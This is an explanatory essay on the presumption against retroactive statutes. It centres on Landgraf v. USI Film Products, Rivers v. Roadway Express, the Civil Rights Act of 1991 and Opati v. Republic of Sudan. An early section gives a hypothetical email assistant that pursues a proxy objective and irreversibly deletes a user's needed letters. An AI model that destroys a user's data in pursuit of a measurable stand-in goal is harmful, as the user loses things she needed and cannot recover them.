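# Limits on Retroactive Correction: Landgraf v. USI Film Products and Harms That Remain After a Rule or an AI Objective Is Fixed

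## How legislatures correct courts, and the Civil Rights Act of 1991

When a legislature changes the law, someone has to decide whether the change applies to past conduct. The leading American authority on that question is *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply a new right to damages to workplace harassment that had happened before Congress created the right. The Court relied on the presumption against retroactivity. A statute has retroactive effect if it attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment, and the Court presumes that such a statute does not govern those events unless Congress clearly said so. A statute that governs only conduct after it comes into force is prospective.

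The default against retroactivity is hardest on people when the new statute is a correction. Suppose a court reads a civil rights law too narrowly, workers lose their cases because of that reading, and Congress then amends the law. The amendment helps later workers, but those who have already lost may get nothing. Similarly, developers can correct an AI system's objective without repairing the damage it has already done. However, the law could often provide a remedy for past losses but does not, whereas no one can repair some of the harm an AI system causes.

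### A corrected instruction and some missing letters

Suppose a company runs an AI assistant that sorts people's email. The assistant is deployed, meaning that people use it for real tasks with real effects, not only in tests. One user tells it to keep her mailbox small, and this becomes its objective. An AI system's objective is what its makers or users train or instruct it to achieve, including any measurable stand-in for the real goal. She really wants to be able to find things in her mailbox, and its size is a stand-in that software can measure. The assistant deletes her largest old messages, including letters from her landlord that she needs for a dispute over a deposit. She notices and changes the instruction, which stops the deletions but does not bring back the letters.

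The new instruction does not affect whether she gets the letters back. If the mail provider saved a copy of the mailbox a week earlier, it can perform a rollback, which means returning a system, file or model to an earlier saved version. That would be restoration, because the mailbox would again be as it was before the error. If no copy exists, the loss of the letters is an irreversible harm, one that no available act can undo. If the company then pays her the value of the deposit, she receives compensation, which is something else of value that does not reverse the loss.

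In most of the legal disputes that follow, compensation is still possible but not required. An employer can pay for discrimination that took place ten years ago, but a rule about which law applies may mean it does not have to.

### What an override is

Courts decide what a statute means when its wording leaves a dispute open. If Congress dislikes a court's interpretation, it can replace it by amending the statute or passing a new one. Such a law is called an override. The legal scholar Widiss (2020) explains in *Communication Breakdown* that Congress can override only rulings about what a statute means, not rulings that rest on the Constitution.

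Congress overrides the Supreme Court's interpretations of statutes fairly often. Christiansen and Eskridge (2014), in *Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011*, found 275 decisions overridden in those years. They counted a statute if it wholly overruled a decision's holding, if it changed the law enough that the same case would now come out differently, or if it left that result alone but changed the outcome of later cases. Most of the overrides were routine updates, often with support from both parties and sometimes decades after the decision. A smaller and much better publicized group is restorative statutes, which Congress passes to bring back the law as people understood it before a court decision. Clarifying amendments are similar, but Congress presents them as statements of what the law meant all along. Both types make the question of past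 harm awkward, because if Congress believes the Court misread the law, it presumably also believes that the people who lost under that reading should have won.

People whose disputes arose before a correction fare better when a court overrules its own precedent than when a legislature overrides it. The court is reinterpreting an existing law, so the new reading applies at once to every undecided dispute, including those over events years in the past. A legislative override typically applies only to later events. Widiss points out that the old reading still governs disputes about earlier events, even when the judge rules on them after the amendment has taken effect.

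Courts are slow to apply overrides even to new conduct. Widiss and Brian Broughman tracked how often courts cited Supreme Court decisions that the Court had later overruled, decisions that Congress had overridden, and a control group that neither had repudiated. They left out the year of the change and the two years after it, when the old reading would still properly govern many disputes. Citations to the overruled decisions dropped quickly. Citations to the overridden ones fell at about the same rate as those to the control group, and after ten years courts still widely cited most of them as controlling law. Widiss concedes that citation counts cannot prove that any single citation was a mistake. Part of the problem seems to be clerical. The main legal research services flag a precedent as doubtful mostly when a later court says so, and they take more than four years on average to flag an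 overridden one.

### Pending cases and final judgments

How far a new statute reaches also depends on where a person's lawsuit stands when the statute takes effect. A pending case is one that has not been finally decided, including one on appeal. A final judgment is a court decision against which no ordinary appeal remains. For example, an employer might mistreat two workers in the same week, and both might sue and lose at trial. The first appeals and is waiting for a decision when Congress changes the law, but the second has let the deadline for an appeal pass. Congress can apply the new law to the first worker's case without reopening a final judgment. To help the second worker, it would have to reopen a closed case, a much bigger step that it tried to take in 1990.

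### The decisions of 1989

*The Civil Rights Act of 1991, Retroactivity, and Continuing Violations* (Presberg, 1994) lists five employment cases among the rulings that weakened the civil rights statutes. The Supreme Court decided all five between May 1 and June 15, 1989.

Brenda Patterson, a Black woman, worked for a North Carolina credit union for ten years until it laid her off in 1982. She sued under section 1981, a provision descended from the Civil Rights Act of 1866 that gives everyone the same right "to make and enforce contracts" as white citizens. In *Patterson v. McLean Credit Union* (1989), five Supreme Court justices read this right narrowly. They held that making a contract ends once the parties have formed it, and that enforcing one means having access to the courts and similar processes. Section 1981 therefore did not cover how a supervisor treats an existing employee. This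 excluded Patterson's allegations that her supervisor had stared at her for minutes at a time, given her more work than white employees, assigned her demeaning tasks and subjected her to a racial slur.

The majority pointed to Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal ban on job discrimination, as the law for such complaints. Title VII was a poor substitute for section 1981, which allowed workers who won to collect damages. At the time, Title VII offered only equitable relief, such as reinstatement and back pay. It also doesn't cover employers with fewer than 15 workers, as the Supreme Court noted in *Rivers v. Roadway Express, Inc.* (1994), the companion case to *Landgraf*.

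In *Patterson*, the Supreme Court also declined to overrule an older, broader reading of section 1981. It reasoned that it should be especially slow to abandon its readings of statutes, since "Congress remains free to alter what we have done." This is a sensible division of labor, but it leaves most statutory errors to Congress, whose corrections usually apply only going forward.

The other case came from Alaska's salmon canneries. Filipino and Alaska Native workers held most of the unskilled jobs on the canning lines, and mostly white workers held the other jobs, nearly all of which paid more. The two groups slept in separate dormitories and ate in separate mess halls. In 1974 a class of nonwhite cannery workers sued under Title VII, partly on a theory of disparate impact, which the Court had accepted in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Under this theory, an employer can break the law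 without intending to discriminate if a practice that is neutral on its face harms one group more than others.

In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court made such suits harder to win by a 5–4 vote. The workers generally had to compare the racial make-up of the people in the better jobs with that of the qualified people in the labor market; comparing the two sets of jobs was not enough. They also had to identify the particular hiring practice that caused the gap. Even then, the employer needed only to produce some evidence of a business justification, and the workers still had to persuade the court.

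### The bill of 1990

Senator Edward Kennedy introduced a bill in February 1990 to answer these rulings, and both houses passed it. The final text, printed as *Proposed Civil Rights Act of 1990* (1990), lists its first purpose as "restoring the civil rights protections" that the Court had limited. Section 15 set out which lawsuits each provision would cover. For each provision that answered one of the 1989 decisions, the drafters used the date of that decision as the cutoff. The damages provision did not answer a decision, so it had no such date to use.

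| Decision answered | What the Court had held | 1990 bill: cases pending on or begun after | Section of the 1991 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* | An employer that took sex into account escapes liability by showing it would have decided the same way regardless | May 1, 1989 | 107 |
| *Wards Cove v. Atonio* | Workers must prove that a particular practice caused the disparity | June 5, 1989 | 105 |
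| *Martin v. Wilks* | People may challenge employment decisions made under a consent decree | June 12, 1989 | 108 |
| *Lorance v. AT&T* | The time limit for challenging a seniority system runs from its adoption | June 12, 1989 | 112 |
| *Patterson v. McLean* | Section 1981 does not cover harassment on the job | June 15, 1989 | 101 |
| None (new damages) | – | Date of enactment | 102 |

The bill would have reached beyond pending cases. Courts would have had to cancel orders they had issued since those dates that conflicted with the new rules, if someone asked in time (within a year, for most of the provisions). Final judgments could also have been cancelled where justice required it and due process allowed. For several of the provisions, the bill would also have paused the deadline for filing a claim from the date of the ruling until enactment, to help people who had never sued because one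 of the decisions stood in their way. The damages provision included none of these measures, but it would have covered suits already under way, including the one Barbara Landgraf had filed in July 1989.

President George H. W. Bush vetoed the bill on October 22, 1990. His main objection was that its disparate impact rules would drive employers to adopt hiring quotas. In his *Message to the Senate Returning Without Approval the Civil Rights Act* (Bush, 1990), he accepted much of the rest, including the extension of section 1981 to the performance of contracts and some new monetary remedy for victims of sexual harassment. He mentioned the reach-back clauses only as "unfair retroactivity rules," in a list of features he said would encourage litigation. The Supreme Court later remarked in *Landgraf* that the Attorney General's accompanying memorandum may have concerned only the reopening of final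 judgments, so the veto is weak evidence that the administration objected to covering pending cases. Two days after the veto, the Senate voted 66 to 34 to override it, one vote short of the required two-thirds (Congress, *Bill Summary & Status*).

### What Congress enacted in 1991

The House tried again in June 1991 and approved a new bill by 273 to 158, 15 votes short of a veto-proof majority according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democrat Rights Bill Passes House* (1991). The version first introduced in the House had retroactivity clauses much like the earlier ones. The Senate's substitute, which became law on November 21, 1991, had none. Two proposals to make the law expressly prospective also failed. Senator John Danforth put a memorandum on the record stating that the law would not apply retroactively, and Kennedy replied that the courts would decide. In *Landgraf*, the Supreme Court thought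 it likely that leaving the clauses out was one of the compromises that allowed the bill to pass.

Congress's *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991) has one general sentence on timing, which provides that the Act "shall take effect upon enactment" except where otherwise specified. One exception, section 402(b), excludes any disparate impact case with a complaint filed before March 1, 1975 and a first decision after October 30, 1983. The parties in *Landgraf* agreed that Congress wrote it to exempt a single lawsuit, the one against Wards Cove. Congress names the *Wards Cove* decision in the Act's opening findings as one that weakened civil rights protection. Yet the cannery workers who lost that case could not use the statute passed in response to it, because section 402(b) excluded them without any need for a presumption against retroactivity.

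The Act as a whole was still an unusually broad correction. Christiansen and Eskridge count as many as twelve decisions that it overrode. But in the 1991 text, Congress no longer described its purpose as "restoring" protections. It wrote instead of "expanding" the civil rights statutes, and the Supreme Court gave some weight to that change in *Rivers*.

Only some of the Act's provisions overrode court decisions, a distinction often blurred in accounts of *Landgraf*. Section 101 was an override, written in response to *Patterson*. It defines making and enforcing contracts to include their performance, modification and termination, and the enjoyment of all benefits and conditions of the contractual relationship. In *Rivers*, the Court declined to apply this section to a dismissal that predated the Act.

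In section 102, the section at issue in *Landgraf*, Congress was correcting its own 1964 statute, not a Supreme Court decision. Until 1991, a worker could prove unlawful harassment under Title VII and still receive no money if she had not lost a job, a promotion or pay because of it. Section 102 allows victims of intentional discrimination to claim compensatory damages for harms such as emotional pain, and punitive damages if a private employer acted with malice or reckless indifference. It does not cover disparate impact claims. Compensatory and punitive damages together cannot exceed $50,000 per person at employers with 15 to 100 workers, and the limit rises in steps to $300,000 at those with more than 500.

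*Landgraf* therefore supplies the rule that courts apply to overrides, although the case did not involve one. Title VII had never provided for damages, so no misreading of it had deprived Barbara Landgraf of them. The two mechanics who sued in *Rivers* had a stronger grievance, because the appeals court for their region had recognized claims like theirs before *Patterson*.

Because the text gave so little guidance, the lower courts split. Presberg cites a count by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law showing that by April 1992, five months after the signing, 84 federal courts had ruled on whether the Act applied retroactively, 49 against and 35 in favor.

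## How Landgraf decides whether a new statute governs past conduct

### Barbara Landgraf's lawsuit

Barbara Landgraf worked the 11 p.m. to 7 a.m. shift at a USI Film Products plant in Tyler, Texas, running a machine that made plastic bags. A coworker, John Williams, repeatedly harassed her with inappropriate remarks and physical contact. She complained to her immediate supervisor without result, then went to the personnel manager, who investigated, reprimanded Williams and moved him to another department. She quit four days later, in January 1986.

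The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles job discrimination complaints, thought that Landgraf had probably suffered unlawful harassment but that the company had dealt with it adequately. She sued, and a judge sitting without a jury found that Williams had sexually harassed her and caused her mental anguish. But the judge did not accept that her resignation was a constructive discharge, which the law treats as a dismissal because a reasonable person would have felt compelled to leave. By the time she quit, the company had taken steps to end the harassment.

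She lost the case because of that finding. She had proved the harassment and the suffering, but in the judge's view she had not lost her job through discrimination, so Title VII as it then stood entitled her to no money.

Landgraf's appeal was pending when the President signed the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Section 102 allowed a worker in her position to seek damages from a jury, so she asked the appeals court to send her case back for a jury trial on damages. It refused in July 1992, and the Supreme Court affirmed on April 26, 1994. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote for a majority of five. Three more justices agreed with the result for different reasons, and Justice Harry Blackmun dissented. All nine accepted that Williams's conduct was illegal when it happened and that the old law provided no damages for it. They disagreed only about which law applied, the one in force during the harassment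 or the one in force when the appeals court ruled.

### The test

The Supreme Court set out the steps for a court to follow when Congress has passed a statute after the events in a lawsuit:

1. Has Congress expressly stated which events the statute governs? If so, the court follows that instruction.
2. If not, would applying the statute impair rights that someone had when they acted, increase someone's liability for past conduct, or impose new duties on transactions already completed?
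3. If it would do any of these things, the statute does not govern those events unless Congress clearly intended it to. If it would do none of them, the court can generally apply the new law to a pending case.

The first step can decide a case by itself, as it did in 1801. An American court had condemned a captured French ship, declaring it forfeit. A week later, the United States and France signed a treaty to return captured property "not yet definitively condemned." Those words plainly covered a ship whose case was still on appeal, so the Supreme Court reversed the condemnation.

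Older cases illustrate each of the second step's three alternatives. In 1882 Congress barred Chinese laborers from reentering the country without a certificate issued when they left. The Court refused to apply this requirement to a laborer who had left before certificates were available, when he had a right to return without one. In a 1913 case, the Court refused to apply a new right to sue over a wrongful death to a case that arose before Congress created the right, because that would have increased a defendant's liability. In 1988 it stopped a federal agency from using a new rule to make hospitals refund payments for services they had already provided.

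The third step rests partly on fairness to people who relied on the old law. Requiring Congress to say clearly that a statute governs past conduct also makes it consider the unfairness of doing so beforehand, and lets its members know in advance how courts will treat a statute that doesn't address the question.

### Had Congress already answered the question?

Landgraf argued that her case should end at the first step. Section 402(a) of the 1991 Act provides that the Act takes effect on enactment "except as otherwise specifically provided." She pointed to two provisions that looked like the exceptions. Section 402(b) exempts the lawsuit against Wards Cove, and section 109(c), in the part of the Act that extends Title VII to overseas employers, excludes conduct before the date of enactment.

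If the whole Act applied only prospectively, both exclusions were pointless and the "except" clause referred to nothing. Courts try to avoid readings that make parts of a statute redundant, and they often infer from an express exception that the opposite rule applies to everything else. On this argument, every provision Congress had not excluded, including section 102, had to cover pending cases.

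The Supreme Court conceded that the argument had "some force" but thought it put far too much weight on two minor clauses. Applying the entire Act to past conduct could have required courts to repeat completed trials and employers to pay punitive damages for conduct years earlier. The Court thought Congress was very unlikely to have decided something so important by implication. The bill Congress had passed a year before, which was vetoed, expressly applied the damages provision to all proceedings "pending on or commenced after" enactment.

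The Court also had more ordinary explanations for the wording. The Act has more than 50 sections, and its drafters may have added the "except" clause as a precaution in case a timing provision elsewhere conflicted with section 402(a). They tolerated some redundancy, since section 110(b), about a training institute, says that it takes effect on enactment, which section 402(a) already provided. The Supreme Court noted that the exclusion in section 109(c) first appeared in a House version that generally did reach pending cases, so it had a function when it was written.

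According to the Court, legislators could not agree on whether the Act should apply to pending cases and knew that the precedents were unsettled, so they left the question to judges, except on the two matters they had specifically resolved. This explains why Congress might include the exclusions in an Act without a general rule of retroactivity, because a court might otherwise have applied those provisions to earlier events.

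The comparison with the 1990 bill is probably the best part of the answer, but dropping the old clauses did not prove that Congress wanted a purely prospective law. The Court acknowledged that Congress might have settled on covering pending cases while leaving final judgments alone. The omission does show that the text contained no clear instruction, which was enough to move the case to the second step.

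### What counts as retroactive effect

The Court went back to an 1814 case for a definition of retroactivity. The case concerned land in New Hampshire, whose constitution banned "retrospective" laws. Under the old rule, people who wrongfully occupied land could not claim the cost of their improvements when the true owner ejected them. A new statute let some of them do so. Justice Joseph Story, hearing the case as a circuit judge, held that the owner did not have to pay for improvements made before the statute passed.

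Story reasoned that a law can be retrospective even if it operates only from its passage. He included any statute that takes away or impairs vested rights, meaning rights a person already holds under existing law, or that imposes a new obligation, duty or legal disadvantage because of past transactions. The New Hampshire owner had been entitled to take back his land without paying for what the occupier had built, and the statute would have required him to pay.

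In *Landgraf*, the Supreme Court defined a retroactive statute as one that attaches new legal consequences to events completed before its enactment. A statute is not retroactive merely because it upsets expectations. As the Court observed in a footnote, a ban on gambling hurts someone who has half built a casino or spent a lifetime learning to count cards, but the ban is still prospective. A law that made casino owners refund their customers' losses from the previous year would be retroactive.

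Landgraf leaves judges a lot of room for judgment. The Court admitted that no test would classify every legal change neatly, and it told judges to be guided by fair notice, reasonable reliance and settled expectations.

### Reconciling Bradley with Bowen

Part of the confusion in the lower courts came from two earlier Supreme Court decisions that each seemed to state a general rule. In *Bradley v. School Board of Richmond* (1974), the Court wrote that judges should apply the law in force when they decide a case, unless that would cause "manifest injustice" or Congress had indicated otherwise. In *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), it wrote that statutes and regulations do not have retroactive effect unless their language requires it. In a case like Landgraf's, the first rule favors applying the new statute and the second favors not applying it. Still, the appeals court began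 with *Bradley* and ruled against her because it thought the new liability would be unjust.

The Supreme Court dealt with the conflict by looking at what it had actually decided in each case. *Bowen*, the dispute about hospital refunds, was a textbook example of retroactivity. In *Bradley*, parents had won a lawsuit to desegregate the public schools of Richmond, Virginia. While the case was on appeal, Congress authorized courts to award attorney's fees to the winning side in such suits. The Court allowed fees under the new statute, including for work done before it passed.

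That award differed from a new liability because the fee was separate from the question of whether the school board had broken the law. Courts could also already award fees on general principles of fairness, as the trial judge in *Bradley* had done, so the board faced no "additional or unforeseeable obligation." On this reading, *Bradley* leaves the presumption in place for statutes with genuinely retroactive effect, and the two decisions are compatible. The Court kept both results but greatly narrowed the sentence in *Bradley* that had helped plaintiffs most.

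New law still applies to pending cases in many situations. An injunction, which is an order to do or stop doing something, governs future behavior, so a judge who issues one follows current law even if the dispute began before the law changed. Changes to jurisdiction, a court's power to hear a type of case, usually apply at once too. In 1978, the Court disregarded a plaintiff's failure to allege that at least $10,000 was at stake, because Congress had abolished that requirement during the appeal.

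Changes in procedure often work the same way, but much depends on how far the lawsuit has progressed. A new rule about filing complaints does not invalidate a complaint already properly filed, and a new rule of evidence does not require an appeals court to order another trial.

### The three parts of section 102

The Supreme Court saw no reason to treat every provision of the 1991 Act alike, so it sorted the parts of section 102 separately.

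The right to a jury trial was the easiest to decide. It is procedural, so on its own it would presumably have applied to any trial held after November 21, 1991, even if the harassment happened much earlier. That would not have helped Landgraf, whose trial was already over. The right also depended on whether the new damages were available, because section 102 lets a party demand a jury only if the plaintiff seeks them.

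Punitive damages were almost as easy to decide, but the Court reached the opposite result. Such damages are meant to punish, so they resemble a criminal penalty. The Constitution forbids ex post facto laws, which impose or increase criminal punishment after the act. Although that ban covers only penal laws, the Court thought that retroactive punitive damages would raise "a serious constitutional question." It would not take up that question unless Congress had explicitly authorized such damages for past conduct, and Congress had not done so in 1991.

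The Court found compensatory damages a much harder question. It accepted that the usual complaints about unfairness were not at their strongest here. Section 102 did not make any lawful conduct unlawful, since Title VII already prohibited the discrimination it covers. Many employers who discriminated already owed back pay. And no one seriously suspected Congress of using compensation to take revenge on an unpopular group, which is one of the dangers of retroactive laws.

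The Court nevertheless held that the provision would operate retroactively if applied to past conduct. Compensatory damages are awarded for a past injury, and under section 102 they are paid by the employer, not from public funds. For workers like Landgraf, who had previously been entitled to no money, the provision amounted to a new right to sue. For workers who could already claim back pay, it increased the amount an employer might owe. The Court also thought that liability for damages affects how private parties plan.

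The caps on damages, which range from $50,000 to $300,000 per worker and exclude back pay, limit this new exposure, but even the lowest cap is a big change from owing nothing. If Congress raised the caps in section 102, courts would presumably not apply the increase to earlier cases unless Congress clearly wanted that. The Supreme Court noted that state courts had consistently treated higher limits on wrongful death damages this way.

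USI gave the argument about planning some support by acting promptly once its personnel manager learned of the harassment. Under the law at the time, an employer owed no damages if it corrected the problem before it became bad enough to force the worker out. The Court reasoned that making USI pay damages afterwards would have involved an element of surprise, even though the harassment was illegal. This seems a fair point about USI, but the rule also protects employers that knew about harassment and tolerated it for years, and the argument is much weaker for them.

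Landgraf and her supporters also argued that covering earlier victims would better serve Congress's goal of compensating victims. The Court agreed that applying a new statute to past conduct often serves its purpose better, but did not think this was enough to justify doing so. Legislators compromise to get a bill passed, and someone who supports new damages for future cases may reasonably oppose them for past ones.

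### Scalia's alternative

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justices Anthony Kennedy and Clarence Thomas, agreed that Landgraf should lose but wanted a stricter first step, in which only a statute's text could supply the clear statement. He thought the majority had weakened the rule by also examining legislative history. He answered the argument from sections 402(b) and 109(c) by writing that "refinement and subtlety are no substitute for clear statement."

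Scalia's larger objection was to the definition of retroactivity. If a statute is retroactive whenever it attaches new consequences to past events, then many changes in procedure and jurisdiction should count, yet courts routinely apply them to pending cases. He thought the exceptions looked random, since an employer who has to pay the other side's lawyers loses money just as one who has to pay damages does.

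Scalia proposed that a court instead identify the activity a statute regulates and apply the statute only to activity that occurs after it takes effect. A rule about expert witnesses regulates the giving of testimony at trial, so it applies to testimony given next month about an accident five years ago, but not to testimony a jury has already heard. For an injunction, the relevant moment is when the judge orders it. Scalia regarded all the provisions at issue in *Landgraf* as regulating workplace conduct, which in Landgraf's case had ended years before the Act.

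This approach explains most of the settled practice without a list of exceptions. But it requires a judge to decide what a statute is for, and many statutes have several purposes. Scalia acknowledged that the purpose would not always be easy to identify.

### Blackmun's dissent

Blackmun would have ruled for Landgraf at both steps. He found her reading of the text straightforward because it gave every word of section 402(a) some effect. Even without that reading, he would have applied the compensatory damages and the accompanying jury right to her case.

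Blackmun argued that the presumption exists to protect vested rights, and that nobody has a "vested right to do wrong," as the Supreme Court had put it in 1865. Employers had been under a duty not to discriminate for almost 30 years. Section 102 changed only the remedy for breaking that duty, and Blackmun saw nothing unjust in making an employer pay for injuries that its illegal conduct had caused.

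Blackmun's argument gives no weight to the size of the liability, though it is appealing and the majority had conceded much of it by admitting that section 102 made nothing newly unlawful. In criminal law, the legislature cannot lengthen a thief's sentence after the theft, even though the thief never had a right to steal. Blackmun could answer that compensation is not punishment, and that someone has to bear the cost of an injury whether or not the employer pays. The two sides would then disagree about whether a person who broke the law has a legitimate interest in how much it will cost. The majority held that the extent of liability matters in civil cases as well as criminal ones.

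### One attorney's fee under three approaches

Suppose a supervisor harasses a worker in March, and she sues the employer in June. In September, Congress passes a statute that lets winning plaintiffs recover their attorney's fees but does not mention pending cases. She wins in December. Does the employer have to pay her lawyer?

Under the majority's approach, she has a good claim to fees if courts could already award them in cases like hers. Her situation would then resemble *Bradley*, and she might recover fees even for work her lawyer did over the summer. If the old law ruled out fees entirely, the result is less certain. A fee would still be separate from the harassment claim, which helps her, but the employer could argue that it had no reason to expect this new obligation in March.

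Scalia used attorney's fees as an example of a hard case for his own test, because the relevant event depends on why Congress provided them. If Congress wanted to encourage people to sue, the relevant event is the filing of the suit, so a plaintiff who filed in June, before the new statute, gets no fees. If Congress wanted to help people carry their lawsuits through to the end, the relevant event is the end of the case in December, after the statute, so she can recover them. Scalia described both possibilities without choosing between them.

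Blackmun did not discuss fees, but the simplest answer follows from his reasoning. The employer had no right to permit harassment in March, and the September statute only improves the remedy, so the plaintiff recovers her fees regardless of what the old law provided.

### Opati: when Congress speaks clearly

These considerations matter only if Congress has not itself settled whether a statute governs past conduct. In *Opati v. Republic of Sudan* (2020), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a statute in which Congress had settled it. In 1998 al Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing hundreds of people and injuring thousands. Victims and their families sued Sudan for helping the attackers. They relied on a 1996 law that removed foreign states' immunity in some terrorism cases but did not allow punitive damages against them.

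In 2004 a federal appeals court held that the 1996 law had only removed immunity and had not created a right to sue. Congress responded in 2008 by creating a federal right to sue for damages, including punitive damages, for American nationals, members of the armed forces, and government employees and contractors. If a court had ruled against a lawsuit because the old law created no right to sue, judges were to treat it "as if" the plaintiffs had originally filed it under the new law. For a limited time, victims of the same attacks could also bring new suits.

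The trial court eventually awarded about $10.2 billion, including roughly $4.3 billion in punitive damages. An appeals court threw out the punitive damages. It accepted that Congress had clearly extended the new right to past attacks and that victims could collect compensation for them, but it found no clear statement about punitive damages.

The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, with no dissents. Congress had expressly allowed punitive damages under the new right to sue and expressly made that right available for past attacks, so it did not need to repeat the words "punitive damages" in the provisions about earlier events. Sudan conceded that the other kinds of damages applied to past conduct, and the Court saw no sensible way to exclude one item from the same list. The statute's wording that damages "may include" punitive damages only gave trial judges discretion to award them.

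Like Landgraf, the victims relied on several provisions read together. Landgraf needed the Court to infer a rule from two exclusions, while the 2008 statute expressly stated both halves of the conclusion.

Sudan also wanted an especially demanding standard for punitive damages because of constitutional doubts about imposing them retroactively. The Court thought this would be unworkable. Justice Neil Gorsuch said Sudan could not say how much "clearer-than-clear" Congress would have to be, as quoted by Courthouse News.

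The decision in *Opati* was narrow. The victims had argued that the presumption against retroactivity does not protect foreign states, because their immunity is a courtesy and not a right. The Court assumed that the presumption applied, without deciding the issue. It also did not decide whether retroactive punitive damages are constitutional, a question it had avoided in *Landgraf*, because Sudan had not raised it. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Permits Retroactive Punitive Damages Against Sudan in Terrorism Cases* (2020), most of the plaintiffs were victims' foreign relatives, who could not use the new federal right and had sued under state law. The Court sent their claims for punitive damages back to the appeals court.

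## Corrective statutes and the people harmed by the reading they correct

A court's reading of a statute applies to past events, so a mistaken reading can defeat claims that arose long before the court announced it. A statute that corrects the mistake usually leaves those claims defeated, because it normally applies only to events after its enactment.

The Supreme Court dealt with this asymmetry in *Rivers v. Roadway Express*, the companion case to *Landgraf*.

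### Two mechanics at Roadway Express

On the morning of August 22, 1986, a supervisor at Roadway Express told two garage mechanics, Rivers and Davison, to attend disciplinary hearings later that day. Their union contract guaranteed them proper notice, which they had not received, so they refused to go, and Roadway suspended them for two days. They filed grievances and won two days' back pay. Roadway then held another hearing, which the mechanics refused to attend for the same reason, and fired them.

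They sued under section 1981 in December 1986, claiming that the charges against them were baseless and that Roadway's real reasons for firing them were their race and their demand for the safeguards that white employees received in disciplinary cases. At the time, the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court for their region, read section 1981 to cover discriminatory firing, so their claim was valid if they could prove the facts.

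The case had not yet gone to trial when the Supreme Court decided *Patterson* in June 1989 and limited section 1981 to the making and enforcing of contracts. The trial judge dismissed the claims because firing someone is neither making nor enforcing a contract. On appeal, the mechanics argued that he had misread their complaint, which also alleged that Roadway had retaliated against them, because of their race, for trying to enforce their rights under the union contract. That claim could survive *Patterson* because it concerned enforcement.

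While that appeal was pending, Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1991. Section 101 extended section 1981 to the termination of contracts, so the mechanics filed another brief arguing that section 101 applied to their case. The appeals court rejected this argument but accepted their argument about enforcement, and it sent the case back for a jury trial limited to discrimination in enforcing the contract.

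The Supreme Court agreed to consider only whether section 101 applied to cases pending when it became law, and held that it did not. The justices divided as they had in *Landgraf*. The mechanics could still go to trial on their narrower claim, but they would have to show that the firing was connected to their demands for proper notice. If the jury decided that Roadway had fired them only because of their race, and not because of the hearings, they would have no claim under section 1981.

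The table shows how the rules would apply to three workers in the Sixth Circuit whose employers fired them purely because of race, and whose lawsuits were still undecided in 1994. The last column shows what would have happened if the Court had overruled *Patterson* itself.

| Date of firing | Did local courts apply section 1981 to firing at the time? | Does it apply after *Rivers*? | Would it apply if the Court had overruled *Patterson*? |
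|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 1990 | No | No | Yes |
| 1992 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The result is oddest for the worker fired in 1986. Courts applied the broader rule at the time, and Congress has since endorsed it, but the narrower rule governs the worker's case.

### The case for treating restorative statutes differently

The mechanics repeated the arguments that had failed in *Landgraf*. They also argued, as Landgraf could not, that section 101 was a restorative statute because it brought back the understanding of section 1981 that nearly all the lower courts had shared before *Patterson*.

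The mechanics saw this purpose as evidence that Congress meant to cover earlier cases. Congress had written section 101 as a definition of the words the Court had interpreted in *Patterson*, and legislators had complained that the decision cut back an established right. If Congress believed the Court had misread those words, the mechanics argued, judges should not keep applying the misreading to people whose cases were still open.

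The Supreme Court was willing to assume that most members of Congress thought *Patterson* was wrong and a break with the past. In the Court's view, that belief explained why Congress might have wanted to help earlier victims, but did not show that Congress had decided to do so. Legislators may accept a decision as a correct reading of a bad law, or not care whether it was correct, and still want a different rule only from now on.

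Even the word "restore" is ambiguous. In the Court's example, a decision reads a criminal statute narrowly, and Congress then broadens the statute and announces that it is restoring the original scope. "Restore" would there mean "to correct, from now on," and nobody would take it as an attempt to punish people for what they did before the amendment. The vetoed 1990 bill had avoided this ambiguity by also stating that its answer to *Patterson* covered cases pending on the date of that decision. The 1991 Act had no such clause, and its supporters and opponents disagreed about whether section 101 restored the old scope of section 1981 or enlarged it.

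The mechanics also argued that, even if Congress's intention was unclear, fairness required courts to presume that restorative statutes apply to earlier cases. They said Roadway could hardly complain of surprise, since the law in its region in 1986 prohibited what they accused it of doing. The NAACP and other groups supporting the mechanics went further, arguing that the unfair surprise was *Patterson*, which had retroactively cut off rights that many workers had already used to win damages.

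This argument is strong for the worker fired in 1986, but as the Court pointed out, it doesn't help the worker fired in 1990, whose employer could have relied on *Patterson*.

The mechanics found some support in an 1870 property dispute. Settlers in California had bought and improved land under a Mexican grant that everyone assumed was valid, until the Supreme Court declared the grant void in 1862. A dissenting justice protested that the ruling would confiscate the property of about a thousand citizens, who had made improvements worth many millions. Congress then passed a law that let the settlers acquire the land, and the Court upheld that law.

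In *Rivers*, the Court distinguished the older case because the dispute there had been about Congress's power to help the settlers, and no one had doubted that it meant to. A law passed to rescue people from a past ruling would also be useless if it applied only to the future, but section 101 still works for contracts ended after 1991. The Court conceded the "equitable appeal" of the mechanics' position but rejected it. A restorative purpose can be evidence of Congress's intent, but it doesn't create a presumption that the statute applies retroactively.

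Surprise is not much of a concern here, so the result rests mainly on the other reason for the presumption against retroactivity, that Congress should make this choice openly. The Court ended by saying that Congress could, within broad constitutional limits, have made the change retroactive and undone the consequences of *Patterson* simply by saying so clearly.

### Why Patterson did not count as a change in the law

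An obvious objection is that if fairness forbids new legal consequences for old events, the Court should not have been able to apply *Patterson*, decided in 1989, to a firing in 1986.

In footnote 12 of *Rivers*, the Supreme Court explained that Congress can choose when a statute takes effect, including an earlier date if it says so expressly. A court interpreting the statute is explaining what it has meant since it became law, and cannot change the date on which Congress made it effective. The Court therefore thought it inaccurate to say that *Patterson* had "changed" the law in the Sixth Circuit. The decision settled what section 1981 "had always meant," and the appeals courts that had allowed claims over firing had been wrong.

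On this view, section 1981 never gave the mechanics a right to sue over a racist firing as such, although courts had mistakenly said it did. Section 101 then created a liability "that had no legal existence before the Act," so the usual presumption against retroactivity applied.

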